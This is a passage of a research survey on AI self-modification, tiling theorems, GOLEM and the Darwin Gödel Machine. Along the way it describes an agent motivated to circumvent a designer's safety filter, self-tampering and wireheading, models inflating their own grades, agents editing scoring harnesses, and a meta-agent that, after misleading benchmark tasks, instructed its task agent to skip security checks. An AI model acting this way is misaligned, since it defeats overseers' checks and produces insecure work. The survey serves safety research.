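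Gumbau Mezquita models self-modification as a rule $\Phi$ that turns each program $x$ into a new program $\Phi(x)$. He calls a rewrite preserving if both programs are safe or both are unsafe. He proves that if $\Phi$ makes at least one safe program unsafe, and meets some technical conditions, no algorithm can tell for every program whether its rewrite is preserving. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of having a preserving rewrite.

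He then concludes, more strongly, that no algorithm can decide whether a program known to be safe will still be safe after its next rewrite. One of his own examples shows that this doesn't follow. In that example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer to every input, and the rewrite deletes every answer except the one to input 0. No rewritten program is safe, so an algorithm can always correctly answer "no" when asked whether a program known to be safe will stay safe. The only undecidable question is whether the original program was safe.

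His conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose a program is safe if it answers 0 to input 0, and the rewritten program gives input 0 the answer that the old one gave input 1. Predicting whether a safe program stays safe then requires knowing whether it answers 0 to input 1, and no algorithm can determine that for every program.

All these results concern arbitrary programs, but a designer can choose which program to build. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops, yet it is easy to prove that a program that only prints one word will stop. Suppose a designer wants a system that always answers with a number from 0 to 10. She writes an outer program that runs an inner program for at most 1,000 steps, returns 0 if there is no valid result by then, and reduces any answer above 10 to 10. She can prove that the whole system always answers in this range without knowing anything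 about the inner program, so the proof still holds however often the system rewrites the inner program.

This example also contradicts Gumbau Mezquita's claim that a lasting certificate is available only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. The designer's system can give different answers after every rewrite and remain certified. He would reply that it isn't fully general, and he describes restricting what a system can do as a sacrifice. That is fair, since no calculation in this system can take more than 1,000 steps, but restricting behaviour is much less drastic than ending all change. The harder problem is that nobody knows how to write "keep people safe" as a property that an outer program could enforce, the way it can enforce "answer with a number from 0 to 10".

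Agents that require proofs also turn down some good rewrites because of undecidability, but undecidability doesn't lead them to accept bad ones. Schmidhuber acknowledges that a Gödel machine ignores any improvement whose usefulness it cannot prove.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that supervision by other AI systems cannot help, because any supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI and therefore need its own supervisor, without end. He overlooks the difference between finding a proof and checking one. The supervised system can be required to supply the proof, and a short, fixed program can check it line by line, however capable the system that found it is. He also proves that any verifier that only observes a program's behaviour on a finite set of inputs can be fooled by a program that behaves well on those inputs and badly on others. This limits testing, but a proof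 checker works from the code, and the proof can cover every input.

A fixed checker brings back the Löbian obstacle if the agent wants to replace the checker with one that accepts proofs in a stronger theory. The old theory cannot prove that the stronger one is consistent, so someone outside the system would have to decide whether to trust it.

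## Trusting later selves under uncertainty: tiling for expected-utility agents

Löb's theorem makes it hard for an agent that acts only on proofs to trust its successors. An agent that maximizes expected utility must also decide whether to trust them, but it can use probabilities to decide. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives conditions under which such an agent does not want to rewrite its later self.

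They first warn that a desirable property is unlikely to tile by itself. Suppose designers argue that an agent will keep a reactor cool through every rewrite because it forecasts accurately and picks the action with the best forecast. If the agent might replace its forecasting code with something worse, the argument holds only for the first version. The designers must therefore show that all the properties the argument relies on tile together.

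Yudkowsky said much the same about protecting the utility function alone. But he described an invariant that programmers enforce, whereas a set of properties tiles only if the agent has no motive to change them. Demski and colleagues think it is worth establishing that the agent has no such motive even if it supposedly can't modify itself, in case its designers are wrong about that. The set can leave out some details, such as the type of hardware, as long as the hardware runs the software faithfully.

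### Why Löb's theorem does not apply

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Its proof uses the fact that whatever follows from provable statements is itself provable, and it fails for probabilities because certainty can drop with each step. For example, an agent can be 99% sure of one statement and 99% sure that it implies a second, yet only 98% sure of the second.

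Armstrong removed an obstacle to trust but didn't show that any agent would trust its successors. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* proposed conditions under which an expected-utility maximizer would tile in any environment, but noted that the proof might have serious problems. Demski and colleagues also call their theorems mathematical sketches.

### Trust and effective policy

In their definition, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify it, given the chance. Trust is relative to a particular set of possible modifications. The two agents can be one system at different times, as in self-modification, or two separate systems. Whether people can justifiably trust an AI is a version of the alignment problem. An AI that trusts people in this sense would not prefer to interfere when they try to shut it down.

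The model describes an agent by its policy, a table that lists one action for each possible observation, including the agent's memories. Some actions also rewrite other entries in the table. Each of these has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the table unchanged, as when a robot only pretends to solder its own circuits.

To find the effective policy, we replace a self-modifying action with an otherwise identical action that doesn't modify the agent, then write into the policy table the entries that the modification would have forced. We repeat this until no self-modifying actions are left. Suppose a robot's policy is to rewire itself at nine o'clock so that it will stop at noon, but its table entry for noon is still "keep working". Its effective policy is to pretend to rewire itself at nine and stop at noon.

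Two agents with the same effective policy produce the same motor output in every situation, even if they produce it in different ways. The effective policy must exist and be unique, so the model excludes modifications that loop forever or change past choices. It also requires every modification to be certain to work.

### Two versions of updateless decision theory

An agent that decides in the usual way, by its current beliefs, often has good reason to distrust its later self. In the thought experiment counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for \$10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent \$100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the flip, the expected value of being an agent that pays is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = \$45. After heads, paying would only lose the agent \$10, so an agent that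 has updated on the result refuses. If that agent could rewrite itself before the flip, it would force its later self to pay.

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, removes this conflict. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it would be in, so it pays the \$10. It also retaliates if it would have wanted to commit to retaliating, so it may not need to give itself a taste for retaliation the way the agent in Shulman's example did.

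Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, chooses a response to one observation at a time:

$$\pi^*(o) = \arg\max_{a \in A_o} E_p(u \mid \pi^*(o) = a)$$

Here $A_o$ is the set of actions available after observation $o$, $u$ is utility, and $E_p$ is the expectation under the agent's prior $p$, which the agent never updates. The agent's own policy is $\pi^*$, whose details the agent may not know.

UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button. The experimenter then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. The agent gets \$10 for pressing green both times, \$5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that the other press is red, whatever it does now, it expects 0.8 × 5 = \$4 from pressing red and 0.2 × 10 = \$2 from pressing green. It presses red, and it can make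 the same mistake both times. Red looks better whenever the agent thinks the chance that the other press is red is above two thirds.

In 2010 Dai corrected this with UDT 1.1, which picks the whole policy at once:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} E_p(u \mid \pi^* = \pi)$$

The maximum is now over all policies $\Pi$. Pressing green both times is worth \$10, more than any other policy, so the agent presses green.

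Not everyone accepts UDT's recommendations. Some philosophers think that UDT and its rivals answer different questions, one about the best policy and the other about the best action. Demski argues against this in *Coherent Care*. He thinks of an agent as a collection of decisions that share a purpose, so good advice for one decision should not work against the others. He admits that UDT has a real drawback, because it gives no recommendation without a prior. A dogmatic prior would therefore ruin a UDT agent's choices just as it ruins AIXI's.

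### Two simple theorems

A world that punished an agent for modifying itself, or for failing to, could give an agent of any design a reason to change. A tiling theorem therefore has to assume that the world is fair. It is fair to punish an agent for walking east, because it could walk another way, but not for being written in C++. Demski and colleagues' first version of this condition, Policy Fairness, requires two policies with the same effective policy to have the same expected utility.

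Theorem 1 states that under Policy Fairness, a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. To prove it, take any self-modifying policy $\pi_m$ and write $\text{eff}(\pi_m)$ for its effective policy. Removing the modifications from $\text{eff}(\pi_m)$ changes nothing, because it has none. The two policies therefore have the same effective policy, and by Policy Fairness

$$E_p(u \mid \pi^* = \pi_m) = E_p(u \mid \pi^* = \text{eff}(\pi_m)).$$

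For every self-modifying policy there is thus an equally good one without modifications.

A UDT 1.1 agent may still modify itself if two policies tie in expected utility. This is safer than the indifference of Everitt's ignorant agent, because the UDT 1.1 agent accounts for the effects of each modification and so loses no expected utility whichever policy it picks. But it could remove a safeguard that it expects to make no difference to its utility.

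Demski and colleagues find Theorem 1 unsatisfying because the agent never really trusts a later self. It makes a single choice that settles how it will respond to anything it could observe. No powerful agent could work that way, since it would have to solve every future problem in advance. This also conflicts with the Vingean principle that an agent should be able to trust a successor whose actions it cannot predict.

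UDT 1.0 is more realistic because it leaves each choice until the agent needs to make it. However, the agent can fail to coordinate its choices, which can give it a motive to modify itself. Suppose the first press in the button game has a third option, which is to press green and also rewire itself to press green the second time. This is worth \$10, so the agent prefers it to pressing red for an expected \$4. The rewiring is a good idea, but it means that the agent's original way of choosing doesn't tile.

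Theorem 2 rules out such cases with a condition called Policy Coordination. It requires that if any policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions must also look at least as good to the agent when considered separately. The original button game violates this condition because pressing green twice is the best policy, but each green press looks worse than a red one.

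Under Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination, a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Suppose it preferred such an action after some observation. Policy Fairness implies that its effective policy would be as good overall as its actual one. Policy Coordination then implies that the action the effective policy takes after that observation would look at least as good as the self-modifying one. But the effective policy contains no self-modifying actions, so the agent would have an alternative to self-modification that looks at least as good, which contradicts the strict preference.

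The proof is valid, but Demski and colleagues think it relies too heavily on Policy Coordination. The agent trusts itself because they have assumed, without justification, that it thinks its own decisions are good, rather than because of anything it knows about how it decides.

### Trusting a choice without knowing what it will be

Theorem 3 has the agent reason about its own method of choosing. Five assumptions replace the earlier two:

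- Limited Self-Modification allows each edit to fix the agent's response to exactly one other observation. The response it forces cannot be another self-modification.
- Fine-Grained Fairness makes an edit worth exactly as much as its harmless twin, if the agent were going to give the forced response anyway.
- Faith in Joint Argmax concerns two choices at once. The agent must expect at least as much from "whichever second choice belongs to the best pair" as it would if it knew which choice that was. (An argmax is the option with the highest score.)
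- Action Coordination requires the agent to be certain that the best second choice on its own also belongs to the best pair.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure requires the agent to be certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it needn't know which actions UDT 1.0 will select.

A simpler button game shows how they fit together. Each green press now earns \$5 and each red press \$2, regardless of the other press. The agent can again press green and rewire itself to press green next time. By Fine-Grained Fairness, this is worth the same as pressing green twice without rewiring, which is \$10, the most any pair of presses can earn.

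By Faith in Joint Argmax, pressing green now and then making the second choice from the best pair is worth at least \$10 as well. Action Coordination lets the agent replace "the second choice from the best pair" with "the best second choice". By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent will make that choice anyway, so the condition adds nothing to simply pressing green now. Pressing green is therefore worth at least as much as pressing green and rewiring. In general, for any self-modifying action $a_m$,

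$$E_p(u \mid \pi^*(o) = a_m) \le \max_{a \in A_{-m}} E_p(u \mid \pi^*(o) = a),$$

where $A_{-m}$ is the set of actions that involve no self-modification.

The assumptions correspond to different links between the agent's goal and its actions. For example, an agent lacks Faith in Joint Argmax if it thinks there is a 20% chance that its own calculation at the second press will favour red. It values that press at 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = \$4.40, so pressing green now is worth \$9.40 in all. Rewiring is worth \$10, so the agent rewires.

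Another agent might be sure that its calculation will favour green but think there is a 20% chance that something like the make/idle agent's veto module will override it. The numbers are the same, but now Knowledge of Decision Procedure fails. If the module exists and is a fault, rewiring is a sensible repair. But if the agent's designers installed it on purpose as a safety filter, the agent has a motive to get round it.

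| Assumption | Theorem | Component it constrains |
|---|---|---|
| Policy Fairness | 1 and 2 | Environment |
| Policy Coordination | 2 | Beliefs about the agent's own choices |
| Limited Self-Modification | 3 | Environment, through the edits it offers |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | 3 | Environment |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | 3 | Beliefs about the agent's own choices |
| Action Coordination | 3 | Beliefs about the agent's own choices |
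| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | 3 | Beliefs about the agent's choice rule |

The fairness conditions are about expected utilities, so they constrain the environment as the agent pictures it. None of the seven assumptions directly constrains the choice rule, because the theorems take for granted that the agent follows UDT without error. The theorems therefore don't cover the small errors in choice that Tětek and colleagues say can compound through successive rewrites.

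### How strong the assumptions are

Theorem 3 fits the Vingean principle better than the first two theorems because the agent doesn't need to know what it will do. Everitt's realistic agent must know exactly how each successor would act, but it can consider replacing its entire policy, whereas an edit in Theorem 3 changes only one response.

Demski and colleagues call this restriction severe. They expect that later work could relax it a good deal, but they doubt that it could be eliminated for agents that learn. An agent can learn from experience whether changing one response was a good idea, but it can never finish observing the consequences of a change that affects infinitely many responses.

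They also consider Faith in Joint Argmax too strong. An agent can reasonably believe that it will pick the best option it can find, but the assumption also requires its estimate of that option's value to be at least as high as if it already knew which option it was. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, which comes close to violating the Vingean principle.

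A commenter on *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* points out that when an agent doesn't know what a policy will do, letting the policy "do its thing" can have a higher expected utility than any particular action. For example, someone who has the instructions for working out a safe's combination should expect more from "the code I'll work out tonight" than from any code she could name now. Faith in Joint Argmax would be easy to satisfy in such a case, because the agent would do worse by fixing the code in advance. It is harder to satisfy when the agent already has a good answer and isn't sure that its later self will reach it.

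Theorem 3 also requires an agent that can calculate what to expect from its own calculations. Unrestricted self-reference of this kind leads to contradictions. Paul Christiano and colleagues developed a framework that avoids them, but no real computer could run it.

### If the agent's faith in itself is only approximate

A later note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, asks what happens to Theorem 3 if the agent undervalues its own future choices by up to some amount $\varepsilon$. The proof uses Faith in Joint Argmax only once, and the steps after it are exact equalities. The error therefore passes through without growing:

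$$E_p(u \mid \pi^*(o) = a_m) \le \max_{a \in A_{-m}} E_p(u \mid \pi^*(o) = a) + \varepsilon$$

In the button game, the agent that valued its second press at \$4.40 instead of \$5 had an $\varepsilon$ of \$0.60 and preferred rewiring by exactly that amount. If Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure also hold only approximately, their errors add to the total.

A small $\varepsilon$ limits how much better an edit can look to the agent, but an agent that maximizes expected utility will make an edit that looks even slightly better. A small $\varepsilon$ also does not limit the harm an edit would do if the agent's beliefs were badly wrong.

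The note then considers agents that face the same choices many times and learn from the rewards, using a model of bounded rationality by Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer. Under its assumptions, the agent's average error falls towards zero, but the agent could keep making mistakes forever. For example, if it made a mistake in rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on, it would make only seven in the first million rounds. Such rare mistakes are a serious problem only if the agent can't undo one of them.

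The result also requires the agent's choices to be independent of each other. In the note's example, option A earns 0.9 or 0.2, depending on a second choice, while option B earns 0.8 or 0.1. A is better for either second choice. But if the agent always makes the bad second choice when it chooses A and the good one when it chooses B, it expects 0.2 from A and 0.8 from B. The player who faced her twin in the prisoners' dilemma had the same problem.

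The note offers two ways to do without independence. The agent can settle for situations in which one option is best even though its choices are linked, but it may then miss the best outcome overall. Or it can commit to exploring, trying every pair of ordinary actions repeatedly while spending a shrinking share of its time on this. It never has to test an irreversible edit, because the harmless twin and the forced response together earn the same reward. In the button game, it can learn what rewiring is worth by pressing green twice.

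The exploring agent needs a repeatable situation with stable average rewards. It also needs to keep its commitment to explore, and by Demski and colleagues' standard that commitment has to tile too. The note's theorem covers edits that fix one response, but it doesn't seem to rule out an edit that deletes the commitment, which is the kind of edit Everitt's chess agent had a motive to make.

### Agents that cannot think everything through

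An ideal Bayesian agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. A real agent doesn't, and Demski and colleagues call its uncertainty about those consequences computational uncertainty. They would like to build a more realistic tiling theorem on the framework in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016). The paper's algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own probabilities, and improves these probabilities over time. It often learns to predict which statements are true long before it has the resources to check them.

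This fits badly with UDT. A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it has done very little computation. A UDT agent does whatever it would have committed to at the start, so it could be bound to a policy chosen using nonsensical beliefs.

Demski and colleagues want the agent to use what it has since worked out unless there is a good reason not to. They illustrate this with a second version of counterfactual mugging, in which the coin may be biased, every bias is equally likely, and the agent sees some practice flips first. If twenty practice flips all land heads, the chance of heads on the real flip is 21/22. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those twenty heads, paying loses about \$5 on average, and UDT refuses. In general, UDT pays only if the chance of heads is below 10/11.

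If the predictor instead bases the chance of the \$100 on how the agent would act across all the practice flips it might have seen, UDT pays no matter which flips it saw, because each case in which it would pay raises its chance of the prize. UDT therefore uses the evidence in the first version of the game and ignores it in the second, without being told which to do. Nobody has yet found a satisfactory way to make an agent do the same with the results of its own thinking.

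Part of the difficulty is defining what the agent observes when it thinks. Thinking changes its beliefs without new information from outside, so Demski and colleagues treat its entire list of probabilities as the observation. But a sentence stating the whole list is longer than any sentence on the list, so the agent has no probability for it. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat modified logical induction to supply the missing probabilities. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few further consistency conditions would give a better theorem, though they expect it to remain "woefully unrealistic".

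### Extensions and the case for a fixed top level

Demski has since relaxed the assumption that edits form a separate class of actions and always work. In *Understanding Trust Project Update*, he describes a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, in which the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its own computation. This model fits Everitt's Mars rover better. Demski considers the paper an incremental improvement and, in notes posted under the username abramdemski (2025), traces it to Scott Garrabrant's suggestion that different instances of a UDT agent could communicate. Communication might help in the original button game, since an agent that could leave itself the message "I pressed green" would have little trouble coordinating.

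The longer-term aim is to extend the results from an agent that trusts itself to people who trust an AI, according to *Abram Demski*, a page from the research mentoring programme MATS. One project listed there would model human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, and study when the first should trust the second. The two inductors would not share beliefs, so the theorems about a single prior would not apply.

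The commenter on Demski's call for collaborators preferred a fixed top level, which would avoid the Löbian obstacle. But Demski has lost interest in that obstacle, because he thinks probabilistic results can avoid it and still be strong enough. He also replied that if designers don't know what algorithm the lower levels have learned, they can't rule out inner agents with their own views about self-improvement. A fixed top level may limit such an agent's ability to act on its motives, but it doesn't remove them.

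A fixed level would help satisfy some of the assumptions in Theorem 3. If it contained the rule for choosing actions, the agent would have good reason to be certain how it will choose, and designers could also use that level to block edits that change more than one response. It would not satisfy the Faith in Joint Argmax assumption, because an agent can know exactly how its later self will choose and still doubt that it will choose well.

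## Fixed evaluators around a changing agent: GOLEM and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Ben Goertzel, an artificial general intelligence researcher, suggested a fixed top level years before Demski and his commenter discussed one. He wanted an agent that could rewrite almost all of itself and still keep its original goals. He thought it would probably not be hard to prove that the agent would keep them if a few basic parts never changed.

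### GOLEM's components

Goertzel (2010), in *Chinese Parent Theorem*, described an evaluator that stays outside the agent and rates each possible future by the agent's original goals. He conjectured, but did not prove, that this design preserves those goals. *GOLEM* (Goertzel, 2014) developed the idea into the Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture and supported it with an "informal but careful argument". Engineers could wrap the architecture around many different AI systems.

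Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, lists eight components:

| Component | What it does | In the fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Goal Evaluator | rates possible future worlds by how well they fulfil the goal | never changes |
| Tester | scores candidate Predictors against the recorded past | never changes |
| Metaprogram | uses the Searcher to find new parts and installs them | never changes |
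| Historical Repository | stores past observations, actions and internal states | keeps its structure, but its contents change |
| Predictor | estimates how likely a program is to lead to each world | replaceable |
| Searcher | looks for better programs | replaceable |
| Operating Program | chooses what the system does | replaceable |
| Memory Manager | decides which records to keep | replaceable |

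The Metaprogram installs the Operating Program with the highest expected goal achievement:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_W P(W \mid \pi)\,G(W)$$

Here $\pi$ ranges over the programs the Searcher has found, $P$ is the Predictor's probability for the world $W$ if $\pi$ runs, and $G$ is the Goal Evaluator's rating. This is the expected-utility formula with a locked utility function and replaceable probabilities.

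Goertzel also considers an adaptive GOLEM, in which everything can change, including the Goal Evaluator. He expects the fixed version to be easier to prove safe, but finds it peculiar to bind an advanced system forever to requirements written by much less advanced minds.

### Whether the fixed parts are enough

Yudkowsky objected to designs that fix the utilities but leave the probabilities free to change. GOLEM partly meets this objection, because the Tester limits which Predictors the system can install. Suppose the make/idle agent runs on GOLEM and has recorded 100 attempts to make, 60 of them successful. If the Tester measures average squared error, a Predictor that puts the chance of success at 0.6 scores 0.24, and one that puts it at 0.3 scores 0.33. The system selects for lower error, so it would not install the second Predictor.

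GOLEM can also keep out the veto module. The Metaprogram evaluates each Operating Program as a whole, and a good Predictor would predict that a program with the veto always idles and is therefore worth 40. The Metaprogram would select a program worth 60 instead.

However, the Tester relies on records that a replaceable part controls. Suppose a new Memory Manager saves space by deleting 45 routine successes and keeping all 40 failures, which leaves 15 successes in 55 attempts. The accurate Predictor's error rises to about 0.31 and the bad one's falls to about 0.20, so the Metaprogram installs the bad one and the agent idles, even though the Goal Evaluator, the Tester and the Metaprogram all worked as their designer intended.

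Even with complete records, the Tester cannot check forecasts about programs unlike any the system has run, so a Predictor with a dogmatic prior would pass. The Searcher could withhold the best candidate, as the proposer withheld the best plan. Each new Predictor may also describe the world in new terms that the fixed Goal Evaluator might misinterpret, a problem de Blanc calls an ontological crisis.

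When a reader asked about wireheading, Goertzel replied that the system could wirehead only by modifying its architecture or its Goal Evaluator. His reply overlooks input tampering. If the system fed false readings into its own records, a Predictor that treated them as accurate would match the records well. The Goal Evaluator would then give high ratings to worlds that don't exist.

Goertzel's conjecture assumes that the Goal Evaluator works correctly and that nobody interferes with the hardware. The agent's own actions could also damage the hardware, so he makes preserving the architecture part of the goal. This gives the agent a reason to avoid any program that it predicts would cause such damage, but it relies on the Predictor for those predictions.

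His later definition of success requires less than keeping the same goals. He calls a system steadfast if, over a long period, it either keeps pursuing its original goals or stops acting. An agent that switches itself off on its first day is therefore steadfast. This condition protects people only if something notices the agent departing from its goals and stops it in time, and none of the eight components has that job. Stopping can also do harm. If GOLEM controlled a reactor's valves, the core might melt after it stopped.

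Goertzel thought that preserving a formally defined goal was easier than building a Goal Evaluator that keeps the spirit of the goal while updating it as the world changes. A second evaluator supervising those updates would need a supervisor of its own, and the series would have to end somewhere, perhaps with a person or fixed code.

### Goals that grow back

GOLEM remained a sketch, and *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), which describes the AI framework that Goertzel helped develop, presents it as a very simplified way to think about systems that revise their own source code. The paper quotes Goertzel's reply to theorists who fear that such systems would drift into megalomania or wireheading. His intuition was that they would more likely become compassionate. *Metagoals Endowing* (2024) looks instead for guarantees, at least probabilistic ones, that a system's top-level goals will stay stable while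 everything else about it changes.

By July 2026 Goertzel had concluded that checking deliberate changes was not enough. In *Goals That Grow Back*, he distinguishes a goal that exists only as a sentence in the system from one the system "possesses". If someone deletes the statement of a possessed goal, the system's memories and habits regenerate a roughly equivalent goal and its control over behaviour. He argues that a perfect check on self-modifications would still let values decay through forgetting, corrupted data and quiet tampering. A system that could regenerate its values but had no check could lose them in a single large modification.

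Whether drift stays limited depends on how much repair happens between changes. Suppose each round of changes and damage moves the system up to 2 units further from its goals, and repair then halves the total distance. If the system starts at zero, its distance after repair can reach 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, but never more than 2. If repair instead removes only 1 unit each round, the distance can reach 100 after a hundred rounds, even though each round looks harmless.

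Goertzel proposes to measure this by damaging copies of an agent in a sandbox and timing their recovery. He had the mathematics when he wrote, but had not yet run the experiments. A goal that grows back could also make an agent harder to correct, because the goal might return after the designers deliberately deleted it. Goertzel accepts that goals should sometimes change, but says the line between intended change and accidental drift is hard to draw.

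### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The best-known system of this general kind uses language models and replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that it is impossible in practice to prove most changes beneficial. For example, a new testing tool might seem sure to help a programming agent but confuse it in a setting the tool wasn't designed for.

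Schmidhuber used tests before he turned to proofs. His success-story algorithm measured how useful a learner's past self-modifications had been. But according to *Goedel Machines*, the learner's modifiable policy determined when these checks ran, so the evaluator was not fully independent of the agent.

The Darwin Gödel Machine begins with one programming agent, a Python program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. The model itself never changes. Each iteration has four steps:

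1. A fixed outer program picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test performance, proposes one new feature, and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The outer program gives the new agent ten programming tasks, and discards it if its code fails to run or it can no longer edit other code.
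4. Surviving agents join the archive, and the more promising ones face larger sets of tasks.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine as relaxing the Gödel machine's proof requirement to empirical validation. The requirement is looser than that suggests, because a new agent has to work but doesn't have to be better than its parent. Scores affect which agents become parents and which one the researchers pick at the end.

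Zhang and colleagues ran 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. In SWE-bench, an agent must fix problems in existing Python projects, and Polyglot has tasks in several programming languages. They then ran the evolved agent programs with other language models and on the other benchmark.

| Test | Starting agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks | 14.0% | 38.0% |
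| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, run with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Evolved on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Evolved on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The two Polyglot results show why selecting agents on a small test exaggerates progress. If 20 agents each had a true success rate of 30% and each took a separate 50-task test, the best score would typically be about 42%. The true gain on Polyglot is therefore closer to the 16.5 points on the full set than to the 24 points on the small one. Gains on tasks and models not used in the search are better evidence that the agents became better programmers, though these gains range from 4.5 to 40.5 points.

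Two comparisons tested the design. In the first, the starting agent wrote all the modifications, so the agents being improved never improved others. Progress was good in the early iterations but soon levelled off. Getting better at programming therefore seems to have made the agents better at modifying themselves, as Zhang and colleagues had assumed.

In the second, the system had no archive and always built on its latest working version, so one poor rewrite made later improvements harder. This resembles the compounding damage that Tětek and colleagues studied, although it arises from lost ability rather than discounting. With the archive, the system could recover. The best SWE-bench agent's ancestors included two agents that scored lower than their parents, and a rule that accepted only improvements would have rejected both. The system can risk such rewrites because the archive keeps all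 the earlier agents available, whereas an agent that exists in only one copy would be left with the worse version.

### Where its goal is

The agent program contains no utility function. The fixed outer program calculates the benchmark score that directs the search. Each agent also receives written instructions for its task, and the language model has whatever tendencies it acquired in training.

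The agent can edit almost everything between those instructions and its output. In the experiments, agents rewrote their file-editing tool so that it could replace a single passage instead of a whole file. They also changed how they select actions by adding a comparison step, in which they make several attempts at a task and a language model chooses the best. The benchmark can expose a fault in that step only if the fault lowers the score.

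Zhang and colleagues mention only the agent's own code when they describe their method, but their ethics statement includes "evaluation harnesses" in the scope of self-improvement. If an agent could edit the code that scores it, it could change its own goal.

One Darwin Gödel Machine experiment works as a test of causal effectiveness. A search run mainly on Python tasks produced an agent that did slightly better on Python and worse on other languages than an agent from a search on all languages. Changing the goal therefore changed the outcome as expected. But the goal has this effect only through selection over many iterations, so changing the benchmark after the search had finished would not change how the best agent behaves.

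Unlike Everitt's realistic agent, a parent in the Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't judge its successor in advance. It writes a new version, and the outer program decides what happens to that version. The goal stays the same because it is in a part of the system the agents aren't meant to change, so the experiment gives no evidence that they would protect it. The experiment also doesn't show whether small errors in an explicit belief distribution would grow, because the agents have no such distribution. To study goal preservation, researchers would have to let agents edit the scoring rule and see whether they left it alone. The language models that graded their own summaries had a limited opportunity of this kind, and they inflated their grades.

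Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, kept a record of every change, and found no harmful behaviour. They warn that if a benchmark doesn't measure safety, repeated rewriting could amplify a fault that the benchmark doesn't detect. One remedy they suggest is an unmodifiable part that evaluates the rest of the system and can halt it. This would add a stopping mechanism, which GOLEM's list of components doesn't include.

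### When the improvement procedure can change too

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several later systems that keep fewer parts fixed or judge agents differently. Gödel Agent changes its own code while it runs, and Live-SWE-Agent improves its tools during a task. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the performance of all of an agent's descendants. This measure is closer to Schmidhuber's target theorem, which covered everything a rewrite would lead to, but it is still an estimate from tests.

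*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides each round of improvement into diagnosing a weakness, proposing a change, evaluating it and putting it into effect. It counts a system as recursively self-improving only if the system can also revise the procedure that governs these stages. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine can improve at diagnosing weaknesses and proposing changes, but they can't change how the outer program runs the search.

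A system called Hyperagents goes further, with a meta-agent that can rewrite both the task agent and its own procedure for making improvements. Pu and colleagues report an experiment by Roesner and Kohno (2026), who put misleading tasks into the benchmark. In response, the meta-agent gave the task agent a standing instruction to skip a security check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after more rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark, presumably because nothing in that benchmark penalized the habit. Keeping the evaluator fixed would not have helped here, because its content was wrong.

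The survey describes other ways measured progress can mislead. Acceptance scores can rise while correctness on an outside measure falls. Storing more skills ought to help an agent, but it can lower performance by making the right skill harder to retrieve. Pu and colleagues also find that studies of systems that reuse a revised improvement procedure look mainly at capability, and that fewer examine whether safety constraints survive or whether people can still intervene. They recommend isolating the effect of a revised procedure by continuing the same system once under the old procedure and once under the new one, with equal budgets.

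### Accepting changes one after another

Several systems from 2026, including three described by Cai and colleagues, have stricter entry tests than the Darwin Gödel Machine. HarnessX checks whether a change makes the agent fail tasks it could already do. Self-Harness requires a better total score on at least one of two task sets and no decline on the other. MOSS requires the user's approval and can restore the old version if the new one fails a health check.

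The guarantee for their own acceptance rule covers any fixed number of updates, even if the updates are not independent. This matters because each agent helps to write the next. The sum of the error probabilities must stay small. If each of 50 updates has a 0.1% chance of a misleading evaluation, the guaranteed gains add up with a probability of at least 95%.

The agent also has to produce acceptable changes. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of producing a change that meets the requirements by enough to allow for measurement error, and the whole evaluation is reliable 95% of the time. With 20 independent attempts, the chance of adopting a good change is at least $0.95 \times (1 - 0.95^{20})$, or about 61%. However, Cai and colleagues construct a case in which the first update is a real improvement but leaves the agent unable to produce another acceptable one.

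All these guarantees concern the average of a fixed reward over a fixed range of tasks. Another theorem subtracts an allowance if the tasks change. The guarantees would still hold if the reward measured the wrong thing.

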